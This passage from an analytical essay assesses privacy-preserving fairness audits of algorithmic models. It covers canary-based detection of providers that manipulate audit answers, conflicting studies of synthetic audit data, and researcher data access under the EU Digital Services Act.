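The paper calls this a lower bound on the effort of cheating, but the theorem shows only that this many changes are enough, and fewer may be too. In the example, ten changes would bring the candidate set's gap down to the tolerance and give the provider about an even chance of passing. Those ten changes are 0.5% of the answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit, and the chance that a canary catches the provider depends on that share.

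The researchers applied the formulas to models they had trained on three datasets: credit card defaults, the COMPAS data on reoffending in the US, and HateDay, a collection of hateful and ordinary tweets. The provider hides half of its gap, and the audit set is half of the candidate set. These are some of the results with 50 canaries:

| Data and groups | True gap | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
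|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, by education | 4.4 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 14.8 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, by race | 16.4 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The oblivious audit makes detection more likely in every row, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, but mostly because the researchers assumed that the provider hides its whole gap in that audit and only half of it in the other. Hiding the whole gap requires changing twice the share of answers. They made this assumption because the theorem's safety margin is larger than the tolerance in all of the paper's cases, so the provider can't reach the target the theorem sets.

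A provider that was really cheating could stop making changes earlier. For COMPAS by race, a normal approximation suggests that about 94 changes would give the provider an 80% chance of passing, which is the paper's target. Fifty canaries would then catch it about 75% of the time, compared with 68% in the ordinary audit and 90% in the table. So the oblivious audit helps, but less than the table suggests. It also can't stop a provider from behaving well on the whole candidate set and badly everywhere else.

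The oblivious audit addresses manipulated answers but not privacy noise, which would undermine it. If an honest provider applied randomized response to its answers at ε = 1, about 13 of the 50 canaries would mismatch. The protocol also doesn't protect the people in the candidate set, whose details both sides can see.

### Synthetic audit data

A company can also keep its real records private and give the auditor artificial ones that resemble them. Two papers from 2025 reach nearly opposite conclusions about this approach. In *P2NIA*, the auditor tells the platform how many records they want and which groups to compare. The platform runs its model on its own customers' records, turns the results into a differentially private dataset and sends it to the auditor. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups from this dataset and never queries the model.

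This avoids the risk, unrelated to noise, that an auditor who invents profiles or borrows them from elsewhere will test the wrong population. *P2NIA* describes a model that predicts whether people in California earn over $50,000. The true gap between men and women was about one percentage point, but auditors who used profiles from other states would have been off by 13 points on average.

The other paper is *Access Denied*, by researchers at Oxford. It compared audits on synthetic records with audits on exact ones and found that synthetic data consistently made disparities look smaller. The designs differ in ways that explain most of the disagreement:

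| | *P2NIA* | *Access Denied* |
|---|---|---|
| Models audited | Income prediction | Reoffending after parole, public health insurance |
| How the data were made | Two DP generators (MST and AIM), or randomized response on every column | One DP generator (PrivBayes) and three without a privacy guarantee |
| Link between group and decision | Preserved on purpose | Left to the generator |
| Comparison | An auditor who queries the model with randomly invented profiles | An audit on exact records |
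| Result | Much smaller errors with MST and AIM | At most 8% of estimates fell within the exact audit's 95% interval |

MST and AIM measure selected small tables with noise, then generate records that fit them. *P2NIA* configures them to measure the table of group, true outcome and decision, which contains everything the audit needs. General-purpose generators are not set up this way, and data from PrivBayes made treatment look equal whether the real disparity was small or large. Three of the four Oxford generators add no privacy noise, so their errors come from poor imitation of the data.

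So the results don't conflict, but those in *P2NIA* are less encouraging than they look. Its baseline is easy to beat because profiles with randomly chosen attributes don't resemble real people. Its main tests also use ε = 10, and accuracy fell at smaller values. The randomized-response version is hard to interpret. As the paper writes the formula, every column gets the full ε, so a yes/no value would flip only about once in 22,000 records, leaving the data practically exact. The privacy losses for a record with 14 columns could then add up to ε = 140.

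The more basic objection is that a platform that knows what the auditor will measure doesn't need synthetic people. For a yes/no decision and two groups, the table of group, outcome and decision has only eight counts, and the platform can publish those with noise. *Access Denied* found such tables reliable at ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000 people. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only tables of this kind, without privacy noise, to examine the tax administration's childcare-benefit fraud algorithm, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

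Synthetic records would be more useful than a table if auditors could use them to answer unplanned questions, such as whether a model is harsher on older women. But the generator has no instruction to preserve the patterns needed to answer those questions, so finding no bias in the records would be weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

### What European law gives researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed attempt to give outsiders a legal right to exact data. It requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo independent audits at least once a year. Article 40 also gives data access to researchers who study *systemic risks*, which include discrimination, illegal content and harm to elections. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT to the covered services as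 a search engine in August 2026, along with Reddit and Roblox. The DSA does not cover ordinary lenders or employers.

The article lets researchers ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data. For non-public data, they have to become *vetted researchers*, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the procedure. The researcher applies to a national regulator and shows, among other things, independence from commercial interests and adequate data security. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides, normally within 80 working days. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request that specifies how access will work. The regulator can have the data sent to the researcher or require a secure environment that the data never leave.

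A platform can ask for changes, but commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal and may justify only tighter security. According to *Access Denied*, the DSA expects platforms to anonymize personal data or remove direct identifiers unless this would make the research impossible. An auditor could argue for that exception with a sample-size calculation showing that local noise would require more people than the platform has.

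So far the right has had little practical effect. Coimisiún na Meán (2025), the Irish regulator responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, surveyed prospective applicants, who expected to submit 602 applications in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. By May 19, 2026, almost seven months after the scheme opened, regulators had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, they had approved none, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, cited in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

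Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the rejections in *If at first you don't succeed*. On the day the portal opened, their team applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The application failed on five of seven criteria. The team had not sufficiently shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential, or explained what it would publish given the data protection concerns. It also failed to prove that its members were university researchers, because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is a legal procedure and needs a university's lawyers and security officers from the start.

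Enforcement has gone further on public data. The Commission has fined X, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

Even an approved request may not be enough for an audit, because the DSA doesn't define "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) finds that platforms tend to narrow the word to aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data, and Meta argued that the law should not require companies to create new data. If regulators accept Meta's view, Article 40 would not support an audit like the one for job ads, in which the platform must calculate scores for people the auditor has chosen.

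### Whether platforms use privacy to narrow access

Burnat and Davidson argue that platforms invoke privacy selectively. They studied policies from 2018 to 2024 and found that X charged researchers up to $5,000 a month for a million posts, while commercial partners could get the full stream. Reddit's data cost about $12,000 a year for a typical research project, and Reddit had a data-sharing deal with OpenAI. They argue that if privacy were the real concern, platforms would restrict paying customers too. Weller made the same point about the platforms' objections to Article 40, saying that platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it.

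This is good evidence about public posts but much weaker evidence about non-public data, because a company that sells public posts has not shown that it would sell private profiles or records of reported content. A fairer test for non-public data is whether the platform gives business partners the same kind of data under weaker protection.

Whatever the platforms' motives, defenders of noise also have a serious argument that exact data could be leaked or misused. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz and passed it to a political consulting firm. Burnat and Davidson accept that the worry about misuse has merit, but reply that universities sign binding data agreements and pass security audits too. But penalties under a contract can't undo a leak. The privacy guarantee on noisy statistics still holds if someone steals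 and publishes them, or later combines them with other data.

The risk also grows with the number of copies. If 602 research projects each received a copy of a platform's records, and each copy had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 45%. Despite their rejection, Goanta and Iamnitchi write that as citizens they would be disappointed if such sensitive data could be accessed without strict safeguards.

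I think this argument is a good reason not to send out copies of raw records, but mostly not a good reason to give auditors only noisy data. Auditors can use a secure environment without receiving copies, although it is still a valuable target for hackers, and a dishonest researcher could still remember what they saw. Refusing exact access also harms people. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) point out in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* that poor anonymization can harm both the people in the data and those whom a biased algorithm treats unfairly. They recommend publishing aggregate statistics and giving auditors secure access to complete, real records when the statistics are not enough.
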